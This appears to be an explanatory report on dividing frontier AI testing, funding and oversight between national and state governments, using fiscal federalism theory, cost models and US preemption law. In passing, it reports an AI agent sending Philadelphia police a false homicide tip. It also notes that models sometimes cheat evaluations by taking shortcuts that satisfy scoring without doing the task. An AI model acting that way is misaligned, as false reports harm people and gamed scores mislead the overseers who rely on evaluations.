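# Coordinating public funding and evaluation of frontier AI between national and regional governments

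## What has to be coordinated, and between which governments

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. National governments now spend money on them, write rules for them and want to know what the newest ones can do. So do many regional governments, including US and Australian states, Canadian provinces and German Länder (all called "states" here). Coordinating these efforts means deciding which level does each job, who pays for it, and how each level gets the other's results.

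A company that releases a model in California has users in every other state the same day, but a state's authority stops at its border. State and local governments have to deal with many of the effects, because they run the police and the schools, license doctors and enforce much of consumer law. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, mentions a case in which an AI agent, a model that works through many steps without human prompting, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A police department can follow up a tip, but few governments can find out whether the model behind it tends to do such things. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for a state where developers have their offices, warned that the risks of frontier AI could have far-reaching consequences "for the state and beyond".

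### Frontier models

"General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, with no separate version for each job. Older models drop out of the frontier as each new generation arrives. This makes it hard to write laws for frontier models, because a developer needs to know before training a model whether a law will apply. Lawmakers have therefore mostly used a proxy, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

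A common threshold is 10^26 training operations. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that it appears in HB 286, a Utah bill that died in the state senate in 2026, and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. The Utah bill also reserved the heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the Union's strictest rules for such models but fall below the threshold in both American bills.

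Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss a strong model and include a mediocre one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability alone and includes the agents and robots that companies build on top of the models. This definition is closer to what worries governments, but a developer would struggle to use it to work out its legal duties in advance.

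Most AI legislation does not concern the frontier in either sense. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 bills on AI of every kind in US state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Laws aimed at frontier developers are much rarer. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by John Bailey from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), examines those of California, New York and Illinois.

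### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. For example, a government might use one to find out whether a new model could break into a company's computer network.

Evaluators first need access to the model. Once it is on sale, they can query it like any customer, but commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal is poor evidence of what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Evaluators therefore prefer to test models before release, with the safeguards off. In the United States, such access goes to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the national evaluator, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports that developers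 frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards under voluntary agreements. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download their parameters. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and a state government with the right staff and computers could have done the same.

The evaluators next have to turn the worry into a task with a measurable result. They might build a simulated company network, plant weaknesses in it and ask the model to reach a particular file. They need a point of comparison, such as how long a professional takes or how far a beginner gets with a search engine. They also have to keep the task private. Developers train models on text from the internet, and once the task and its solution are there, a good score may only mean that the model has seen the answer. Tests about biological or chemical weapons are harder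 to prepare, because a good question can itself be sensitive and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Preparing them requires staff with security clearances and a secure place to work.

The evaluators then run the task many times, because the same model behaves differently from one attempt to the next. A model often does far better with better tools and instructions, so evaluators who put little effort into these will underestimate what a determined attacker would get from it. With agents, evaluators also have to check more than the final result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and only someone who examines all the steps will notice. There is still no standard process for testing how safely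 agents act in the real world.

Interpreting the numbers takes as much expertise as producing them. If the model reached the file in three runs out of ten, how alarming that is depends on how closely the simulated network resembles real ones, whether it had any defenders, and how easily an attacker can try ten times. A score of zero may mean that the model lacks the skill, refused, or had poor tools. A high score can come from cheating, where the model takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without accomplishing the task. CAISI's research blog has a post on this problem, and the post appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the centre under the name it acquired in 2026.

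Evaluation capacity means the staff, computing power, test sets, security clearances and access to models that this work requires. Computing power and test sets are fairly easy to get. Running a model takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train it, and many test sets are public, though they become outdated. People who can design a good cyber or biology test are scarce, and governments compete with developers for them. National governments grant clearances, and developers control access to their unreleased models and can generally refuse it.

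Even national evaluators are small. CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the Associated Press reports, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. (It worked from public information, so any capacity that a government keeps secret would not show up.)

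For the American states, the nearest evidence is a survey of 33 states and territories by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% named insufficient staffing among their biggest challenges. The survey covered the states' own use of AI (policies for employees, training, and reviews of what agencies want to deploy), not frontier testing. But overseeing that use is easier than testing frontier models, and a state that struggles to staff the easier job is unlikely to have a team of cyber and biology evaluators.

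### Spending, evaluation and oversight

It helps to keep apart three things that governments might coordinate, because the case for doing them jointly differs.

Spending covers public money for advanced AI, including computing centres, research grants and the budgets of the evaluators themselves. California's CalCompute project is to offer computing power to startups, academic researchers and nonprofits, according to an article in Lawfare. A state agency has until January 2027 to draw up the project's framework. Canada's national government plans a public AI supercomputer, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. If national and regional governments plan such projects separately, they may build the same facility twice or leave a need unmet because each expects the other to meet it.

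The argument for sharing is unusually strong for evaluation. A model's parameters are the same in Sacramento and Albany, so one sound test of whether the model can help someone make a pathogen serves every government that sees the result. A second evaluator with different methods may catch errors in the first one's work, but a fiftieth would add very little. The argument is weaker for questions about how a model is used. Whether a model gives sound advice once a state's child welfare office has connected it to case files also depends on the files and the office, so a national test would not settle it.

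Oversight consists of rules, incident reports and enforcement. Each government enforces its own law on its own territory, so some repetition is unavoidable. Governments need to coordinate so that a developer can obey all the rules at once, and so that a report sent to one government also reaches the others that need it. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a panel in December 2026 that differing state requirements and definitions could complicate matters for companies that operate nationwide (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), but his examples came from online safety law. Rules on frontier models may differ less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they manage serious risks.

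In the United States, oversight of frontier developers and the capacity to evaluate their models currently sit at different levels of government. California's frontier law, SB 53, lets developers design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The state has limited means of checking those claims, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. The national government has an evaluator, CAISI, but no comparable statute. NIST's list of the bodies CAISI coordinates with includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office, the intelligence community and other federal entities, but no state body. State officials cannot read CAISI's results either, because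 it has stopped publishing its research.

### Two kinds of federation

How hard it is to close such a gap depends partly on whether the level of government that makes a law also carries it out. In the United States, each level mostly carries out its own laws, so a developer can answer to both federal and state officials for the same model. Because neither level can ordinarily give orders to the other's staff, the two have to work together by agreement or through grants. Australia and Canada broadly follow this pattern. All three countries have exceptions, such as US programmes that states run under national rules in return for national money.

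In Germany, the national parliament writes most of the important laws, and the Länder governments vote on national legislation in the Bundesrat, the second chamber. The Länder also carry out most of these laws with their own officials, so a company faces one rule applied by up to sixteen administrations. The usual worry is uneven application rather than conflicting statutes. AI is a partial exception, since Germany's AI supervision law gives the central role to a national agency. The European Union is not a federation, but its member states likewise enforce much of what it enacts.

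State officials in both systems need evaluation results. An American state needs them to enforce its own frontier AI law, while a Land may need them to apply a law that another legislature passed.

Both systems also have shared powers, meaning subjects on which either level may legislate. When their laws conflict, valid national law generally prevails, and this displacement of state law is called preemption. How much state law is displaced depends on whether the national rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a national law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and one state wants the report within 24. The state's stricter deadline stands if the national rule is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act has moved from a ceiling towards a floor. Its July 2026 text would bar new state obligations on developers in several areas, whereas a November outline, described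 in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), would let more protective state laws survive.

A spillover is a benefit or harm from one government's action that falls on people outside its territory. Testing produces large beneficial spillovers. If a thorough evaluation costs $5 million and is worth $1 million to each of fifty states, it is worth $50 million in total, but a state that paid for it alone would lose $4 million. If each state decides separately, they might never commission it. Harm also spills over when weak oversight in a developer's home state allows the release of a model that criminals use elsewhere.

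Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, drew on this idea at the December panel. According to Keith, Fiefia would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the national government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division has some practical merit, but spillover cannot fully justify it, because fraud and deepfakes cross state lines just as easily. The better reason for leaving them to the states is probably that state officials are closer to the victims and already have consumer and criminal laws to enforce.

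### The position in December 2026

At the beginning of December 2026, no federation had joined its national and regional governments in a single working system for frontier models. In the United States, CAISI evaluates models, and the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is responsible for coordinating the federal effort (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have frontier statutes, but there is no national one. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, though Lau, Frame and colleagues think that states may still move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities check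 most other AI systems. Germany's main authority is the Federal Network Agency. Australia has an AI Safety Institute and, since July, an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Office of AI* (2026) outlines a planned standard that covers large data centres and copyright but does not mention frontier testing. Canada's national strategy of June 2026 promises to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute's capabilities so that it can evaluate models transparently, but the Prime Minister of Canada announced no role for provincial governments in that work.

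## Deciding which level of government does which task

Frontier AI is too broad a subject to assign to one level of government, so governments can divide responsibility more sensibly if they decide who should do each task separately. For example, running a biology test on an unreleased model requires secure computers and staff with security clearances, while deciding whether a county hospital should buy a product built on that model requires someone who knows the hospital. Most of the work falls into seven tasks: testing models, writing standards for the tests, approving private auditors, receiving incident reports, enforcing the law, buying AI for public use, and funding computing power.

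### Four questions to ask about each task

The economics of federalism offers a starting point. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, recommended that a public service go to the lowest level of government whose territory takes in its benefits and costs. On that basis, each task starts with the states and moves up only for a reason. Four questions bring out the reasons:

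- How far do the effects spill over into other states?
- How large are the fixed costs, meaning those that a government pays however many models it deals with?
- Who has the secrets, and the access to models, that the task requires?
- Who has the local knowledge?

Wide spillovers, high fixed costs and a need for access to national secrets are reasons to give a task to the national government, while a need for local knowledge is a reason to leave it with the states. When these reasons conflict, governments can often split the task. For instance, a national office might keep the database of incidents while state officials investigate incidents in their own hospitals and schools.

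In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) distinguished three cases of pollution, which give a rough scale for spillovers. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so local governments cannot control the result and a central standard makes sense. Contaminated drinking water harms almost only the people who drink it, so each locality can choose its own standard. Most air and water pollution lies in between, and Oates expected neither uncoordinated local standards nor a single uniform one to work well for it. A model's ability to help with cyberattacks resembles carbon dioxide, because the victims could be anywhere. A school's poor choice of tutoring software resembles drinking water. Incident reports lie in between, because an accident happens in a particular place but the same model could cause it again elsewhere.

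Governments seem to spend less on a task when outsiders share the benefit. A study cited by Oates found that, under the US Endangered Species Act, states tended to spend less, relative to the federal government, on species that need a large habitat.

Frontier testing has high fixed costs. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposed federal framework and identified expert staff and classified computing environments as the main costs. A government needs most of these whether it tests two models a year or twenty.

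High fixed costs are a reason for governments to share a facility and a reason not to require each one to build its own. In a study described by Oates, Dinan and colleagues examined a national limit on certain contaminants in American drinking water, which large water systems can remove for far less per household than small ones. They estimated that the uniform limit left households in the smallest systems worse off by $650 or more a year. A national law requiring every state to run its own frontier AI tests could leave smaller states worse off in the same way.

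National governments usually have more classified information and better access than regional ones, but the office that runs the tests may not have either. According to Khan, CAISI staff still lacked the clearances to receive some of the relevant material, and agencies outside the Commerce Department had no established channel for contributing classified cyber and weapons data to its evaluations. Planners should therefore ask which office holds the material now and how evaluators could get it.

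Local knowledge matters most where officials use AI on the public. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty cases of American governments using various kinds of AI. Federal agencies used it mainly for surveillance, enforcement and regulatory oversight. States often combined assistance with gatekeeping, particularly in welfare and public health, while cities tended to use it for everyday services. Dedyaev was looking for patterns rather than a representative sample, so the cases don't reliably show how common each use is. They do suggest that a tool that is harmless for sorting complaints to a city could need much closer checking in a state welfare office.

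### Oates's decentralisation theorem

A theorem that Wallace Oates published in 1972 gives the presumption in favour of the states a formal basis. It applies to a public service whose benefits stay inside each state and which a state can provide, in any amount, as cheaply as the national government can. For such a service, letting each state provide the amount that best suits its own residents is at least as efficient as having the national government provide the same amount everywhere. Lipatov and Weichenrieder (2016), in *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation*, summarise the conditions as no spillovers and no economies of scale.

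If ten inspections of school software a year would suit one state and two would suit its neighbour, a national rule of six would give the first state too few and the second too many. The states could do no worse by choosing for themselves, because either could still choose six.

This argument assumes that the benefits stay inside the state, that the national government has no cost advantage, and that it would provide the same amount everywhere. It also assumes that each state will choose the amount that suits its residents and can deliver it. A national government could in principle vary the amount by state, but Oates argued that it usually does not, because it knows too little about what people in each place want and because political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give one area more than another.

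Several of these assumptions fail for frontier model testing. When one state tests a model, every other state benefits, and one national team can serve fifty states without hiring fifty times the staff. A state may also be unable to deliver the testing its residents want if developers refuse it access to unreleased models. Uniform testing does little harm, because states that receive the same result can still accept different levels of risk.

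The theorem applies much better to buying AI. The benefits of a purchase and the effects of any mistakes fall mostly on residents of the state that buys the product, fixed costs are modest, and what suits one agency may not suit another.

When its assumptions fail, the theorem no longer favours the states, but central provision is not necessarily better, and the losses under each still have to be compared. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe a two-community model by Besley and Coate in which local provision is better when spillovers are weak and central provision is better when they are strong. They also discuss models in which communities reach an efficient result without a central government by paying one another voluntarily, though they regard these as perhaps exceptional. American states could try something similar by setting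 up a joint evaluator, but such regional bodies have a mixed record on environmental policy. Oates reports that a Delaware River commission of four states and the federal government had broad powers from 1961, but its members never managed to put the region ahead of their local interests.

### What sharing an evaluator saves

Governments can save money by sharing an evaluator if coordination costs are low enough. Suppose n governments each want to evaluate the same M models a year. An evaluator has a fixed cost F for staff and facilities, plus a cost v for each model tested. If the governments work separately, they pay n × (F + vM) in total. If they share one evaluator, they pay F + vM once, plus a coordination cost c for each government, which covers liaison staff, secure communications and time spent agreeing on priorities. Sharing is cheaper as long as c is below (1 − 1/n) × (F + vM).

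In this illustrative example, which is not based on any real budget, ten governments each need evaluations of the same twelve models a year. An evaluator has a fixed annual cost (F) of $20 million and a cost per model (v) of $0.5 million, and sharing one adds an annual coordination cost (c) of $1 million per member. A government working alone pays $26 million a year, so ten pay $260 million. A shared evaluator costs $36 million including coordination, or $3.6 million per member. Coordination would have to cost each member $23.4 million a year to cancel out the saving.

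That comparison overstates the savings from sharing, because most of the ten governments would never have built an evaluator. If only two would have built one, separate testing would cost $52 million and sharing would save $16 million. If only one would have, sharing would cost $10 million more than leaving the work to that government, but the extra money would give the other nine results they would otherwise lack.

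The saving also depends on governments wanting the same test. Suppose instead that the ten governments are reviewing software for their schools, and each is considering ten products that no other government is buying. Let the fixed cost F be $100,000 and the cost per product v be $20,000. Separate reviews cost $3 million. A shared office saves nine of the ten fixed costs but still has to review all hundred products, so it costs $2.1 million before coordination. If coordination costs $100,000 per member, the total rises to $3.1 million, which is $100,000 more than separate reviews.

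An evaluator shared by a consortium of states would save just as much on fixed costs as a national one. The reasons to prefer a national evaluator are that it is more likely to obtain security clearances and access to unreleased models, and that states have difficulty running joint bodies.

### Whether to pay for a second evaluator

If a shared evaluator misses a hazard, every government that relies on it misses the hazard too. A second evaluator helps only when it catches hazards the first one misses, which happens less often the more their mistakes overlap.

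Suppose that each evaluator misses a given hazard with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one evaluator's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same things. The chance that both miss is the product of the two separate chances plus their covariance, an identity that *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies to redundant AI components. For two events with the same probability p, the covariance is r × p(1 − p). The chance that both evaluators miss the hazard is therefore:

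p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each evaluator misses a hazard with probability p = 0.2, one working alone misses 20 hazards in every 100. If their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss the same hazard with probability 0.04, so adding a second evaluator reduces the number missed from 20 to 4. If r = 0.5, the probability is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, and both miss 12 hazards. This correlation halves the benefit of the second evaluator, which catches 8 extra hazards instead of 16.

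Correlations this high occur between AI systems that check the same cases. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examined two AI agents in a triage system, each of which was wrong in a little under 20% of cases. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent, and the correlation was about 0.61. More than half of the system's errors occurred when the agents agreed, so a supervisor who reviewed only disagreements would have missed most of them. Two government evaluators could be more or less alike than these agents, but their agreement should be treated with the same caution.

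Correlation between checks raises the chance of joint failure by an even larger factor when each check is reliable. In an example from *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two steps each fail 5% of the time. If they served as backups for each other, the correlation between them would raise the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%, which is nearly seven times as high.

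Even evaluators who work independently can make correlated mistakes, because some hazards are harder to find than others. Their mistakes will overlap more if they use the same test sets, tools and advice from developers. A second national office staffed from the first would probably add little. An evaluator with its own tests and methods would add more, even if it were somewhat less skilled. Governments could measure the overlap by giving both evaluators models whose hidden capabilities are already known to the government, and counting how often both miss the same capability.

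The value of a second evaluator depends on how much damage it could prevent. In the illustration above, it costs another $26 million a year and, with r = 0.5, catches an additional 8% of hazards. According to CSIS, several state frontier bills define a catastrophe partly by damage of more than $1 billion. If each catch prevents $1 billion of damage, the second evaluator saves an average of $80 million per hazard of that size, so it pays for itself if such a hazard arises about once every three years. If the two evaluators' mistakes were independent, one every six years would be enough. Both estimates assume that someone acts on the warning, which an evaluator without legal powers cannot guarantee.

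Using two evaluators also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags about 10% of safe models, and their false alarms are independent, about 19% of safe models will be flagged by at least one. Governments need to agree beforehand on what happens when the two disagree. Two shared evaluators are still affordable in the ten-government example. They would cost $62 million including coordination, less than a quarter of the cost of ten separate ones.

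### The argument over federal leadership of testing

OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, wants the federal government to lead on frontier safety. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that frontier testing needs "technical expertise, resources, and access that no state can fully replicate". He said states should not have to conduct highly technical reviews or make national security decisions for the whole country. He would strengthen CAISI and leave the states to experiment in other areas, such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

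OpenAI has an interest in having a single federal tester, which would spare it from dealing with several. The framework it proposed in June 2026, which Khan reproduces, would also limit what that tester could do. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If it ran out of time because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework was in place.

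Spillovers, fixed costs and access still favour testing by a national evaluator, regardless of who makes the argument. But they are not reasons to make it the only evaluator, or for states to give up their frontier AI laws. A state can require a developer to disclose its test results without running any tests itself.

Supporters of a state role reply partly that states can try out a policy before the whole country adopts it. CSIS reports that the strictest state proposals for frontier models failed and more moderate ones became law. For example, the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 did not reappear in its successors. California and New York both considered compulsory third-party evaluation but dropped it from their final laws, while Illinois adopted it. Congress can now watch what happens under each approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts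 prepared at the governor's request, likewise expects states to pioneer policies while working towards harmonised rules.

American states tried out tradable emissions permits in the 1970s and 1980s, and Oates doubted that the national system for sulphur emissions would have followed in 1990 without these trials. Lehane largely accepts that states can play a similar role in frontier AI. He credits California, New York and Illinois with aligning their laws to build a common approach that Congress could adopt. His proposal to confine later state experiments to other subjects assumes that states have already learned most of what they can about frontier safety, but the disagreement over third-party evaluation suggests otherwise.

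The argument for treating states as policy laboratories also has limits. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody will learn within a few years which state law prevents more of them. States can compare how much the laws cost to obey, how informative the disclosures are and whether audits find problems. They can learn much less from experimenting with their own testing facilities, because it is already fairly clear that these would be expensive and lack access.

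States also act as a backstop when the national government does not act. In October 2023 a presidential order required developers of models above 10^26 operations to report their safety-test results, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. That order is no longer in force. The June 2026 order set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, according to CSIS. A new president can revoke a federal duty that rests on a presidential order, whereas state statutes stay in force unless a legislature repeals them or valid national law displaces them. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy on AI in general, identifies a lack of federal oversight as one motive for such policy.

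Khan raises a related timing problem. Congress could preempt state laws in one sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the evaluation methods that are supposed to replace them. If Congress preempted first, the state rules would be gone before the federal ones worked. A safer sequence would keep the state duties in force until the national evaluator had tested a set number of models and shared the results with the states.

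The environmental evidence that Oates reviewed gives limited support to the idea of a race to the bottom, which opponents of state rules sometimes fear and in which states weaken their laws to attract investment. One study of the years 1977 to 1994 found that states spent more on pollution control when their neighbours were strict, but did not spend less when their neighbours were lax. Other studies found that polluting plants favoured places with looser regulation, so states do have a reason to loosen their rules. Relocation may help AI developers less than it helps factories, because a developer that moves its offices still wants customers in the state it left.

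On balance, the national government should lead the testing, and states should keep the power to demand the results. States should also be able to commission an independent test if no national one takes place. This would cost far less than a permanent state laboratory, but it would work only for models that the state or its contractor could access.

### Allocating the seven tasks

Testing is the clearest case for national leadership. Test standards resemble emission standards for cars. Oates observed that building fifty versions of a car would be wasteful, but that the United States might reasonably have two standards, as it did when California set a stricter one. A national body could similarly write a basic test standard and one stricter version for states that want it.

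Before governments decide how to approve private auditors, they need to decide whether to use them for this work. Private assessors are useful when there is too much work for officials, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers and suggests that the government could assess them itself. It might do so sooner, and it would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own assessor. Illinois has already chosen to require audits, though, so someone has to decide which auditors are qualified. With a single national register, auditors would not have to apply to each state, but states would need to be able to approve their own auditors until it opened.

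Enforcement is harder to assign to one level, and in Germany the degree of central supervision has been disputed. A national regulator is better placed to deal with a defect in the model, because it affects everyone, while state officials are better placed to deal with a fraud or an unsafe product that harms their residents. Public computing can also be divided between levels. The national government can more easily cover the high fixed costs of the largest machines, but a state is likely to know more about which of its universities and small companies could use them.

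The table applies the four questions to each task. Its entries are judgements that assume a federation with a working national evaluator. Without one, the states' fallback powers matter more.

| Task | Spillovers | Fixed costs | Secrets and access | Local knowledge needed | Suggested allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Large | High | Mostly national | Little | National evaluator leads; a second evaluator uses different methods; states receive results and can commission tests if none takes place |
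| Writing test standards | Large | Moderate | Partly national | Some, for particular uses | National body writes a basic and a stricter standard, with advice from states |
| Approving auditors | Large | Moderate | National for classified work | Little | National body keeps one register; states approve auditors until it opens |
| Receiving incident reports | Large for model defects, small for local errors | Moderate | Partly national | Considerable | National office collects reports and passes them to affected states; states investigate local effects |
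| Enforcing the law | Mixed | Moderate | Developers hold most evidence | Considerable for harm to residents | National regulator leads on model defects; states enforce their own laws and handle local harm |
| Buying AI | Mostly small | Low | Usually little | High | The agency that will use the product decides, with national test results to hand |
| Funding compute | Moderate | High | National for classified systems | Some | National government funds the largest and classified systems; states fund access for local users |

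## Checking what each level may lawfully do

This division of tasks has to fit the constitution of the country that adopts it. Two rules matter most in the United States. Valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, so Congress could end most state regulation of frontier models. But Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme, so it needs the states' consent for much of the work it might want them to do.

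### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". State judges must apply valid federal law even when a state statute conflicts with it.

A court deciding whether a state AI law can stand first looks for a valid federal law. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, but these include power over interstate commerce, which easily covers a model with customers in all fifty states. The court then checks for express preemption, which means a clause in the federal law that displaces state law, and decides how far that clause reaches.

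Federal law can also displace state law by implication. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room, as with the radiation safety of nuclear power plants. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's purpose. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, so opponents of state frontier AI laws have little federal law to base any of these arguments on.

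A state rule does not conflict with a federal one merely because it is stricter. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident under federal law and 24 under state law can obey both by reporting within 24. But the state rule could still be blocked if Congress meant 72 hours as a deliberate compromise rather than a minimum standard. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had chosen to let carmakers phase in airbags alongside other restraints, and the Supreme Court blocked a state lawsuit that would in effect have required airbags at once. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company argued that federal approval of its label ruled out a state claim that the warning was too weak. The Court disagreed because the company could have strengthened the warning itself. Courts would be more likely to block a state's extra audit requirement if Congress had deliberately let developers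 choose how to prove their models safe.

An executive order is weaker than a statute. It directs federal officials and can displace state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply with an international court's judgment about certain foreign prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that his directive did not override Texas's procedural rules. A president who wants to remove state AI laws can direct federal lawyers to challenge them, but a court has to decide whether the laws are invalid.

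### What Congress cannot order states to do

The rule against commandeering bars the federal government from ordering state governments to regulate. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. For the same reason, Congress could not make a state agency inspect developers' safety plans or make state attorneys general enforce a federal frontier AI law.

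The federal government can invite states to help enforce its rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the official guide to the July text of the FRONTIER Act, describes an opt-in scheme for state attorneys general. Those who join would receive audit and incident reports from developers and could seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A state that did not join would have no duties under the scheme.

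In *Printz*, the Court distinguished laws that only require states to give information to the federal government and did not rule on them, so a federal law requiring states to forward incident reports to CAISI might be valid. A voluntary agreement would avoid the legal question. Congress can also regulate a state that does the same thing as a private company, so if a state university trained a frontier model, Congress could probably apply the same safety rules to it as to any other developer.

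*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to prohibitions. Congress had barred states from authorising sports betting, and the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot order it to pass one. To displace state law, a federal statute must regulate private parties by giving them duties or rights. The Court did not require particular wording, and it accepted an airline law that forbids states to regulate fares because, in substance, the law gives airlines a right to set their own.

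This distinction matters for a federal ban on state AI rules that puts nothing in their place. Opponents could call it an order to state legislatures, while supporters could compare it to the airline law and say it gives developers a right to operate free of state rules. The supporters have a reasonable case, but no court has settled the point for AI. The FRONTIER Act is less open to this objection because it would put federal duties on developers.

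### Attempts to displace state AI laws

The first major attempt was a budget bill provision for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. The news agency AP reported that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, played a key role in defeating it. Supporters revived the measure that November, but Congress did not pass it. *ALERT* (2025), a statement by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called the revived measure "AI amnesty".

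President Donald Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of fighting state AI laws in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. Without a federal frontier AI statute to rely on, the task force needs another legal basis, such as the order's suggestion that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

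That argument is hard to win against a law that treats local and outside companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. California's frontier law applies to developers wherever they are based, and several of the largest are headquartered in the state, so it would be hard to show that California was protecting its own industry. The task force could still argue that the burden on commerce clearly outweighs the local benefit, but such claims rarely succeed.

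The best-known suits concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a general AI law aimed at discrimination in decisions such as hiring and medical care. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, so the suits set no precedent on how far a state may go. They may have added to the pressure for a rewrite, but Polis already had reservations when he signed the original. The new law relies mainly on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

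Federal officials can also influence state law without going to court. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, the state's frontier AI bill. The letter had no legal force. The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, Broadband Breakfast notes, but it then died in the senate.

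On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for others' unlawful use of their products. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and would still control where data centres go and how their own agencies buy AI. If Congress enacted it, the bar on regulating AI development would apply to the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It could also affect Republican states. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Yeshiva University, told AP that it "could knock out parts of Texas's AI code".

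On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under this statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The proposal stems from the December order, which asked the FTC to consider state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs. The argument is that if altering them deceives customers, a developer cannot obey both the state law and the federal ban.

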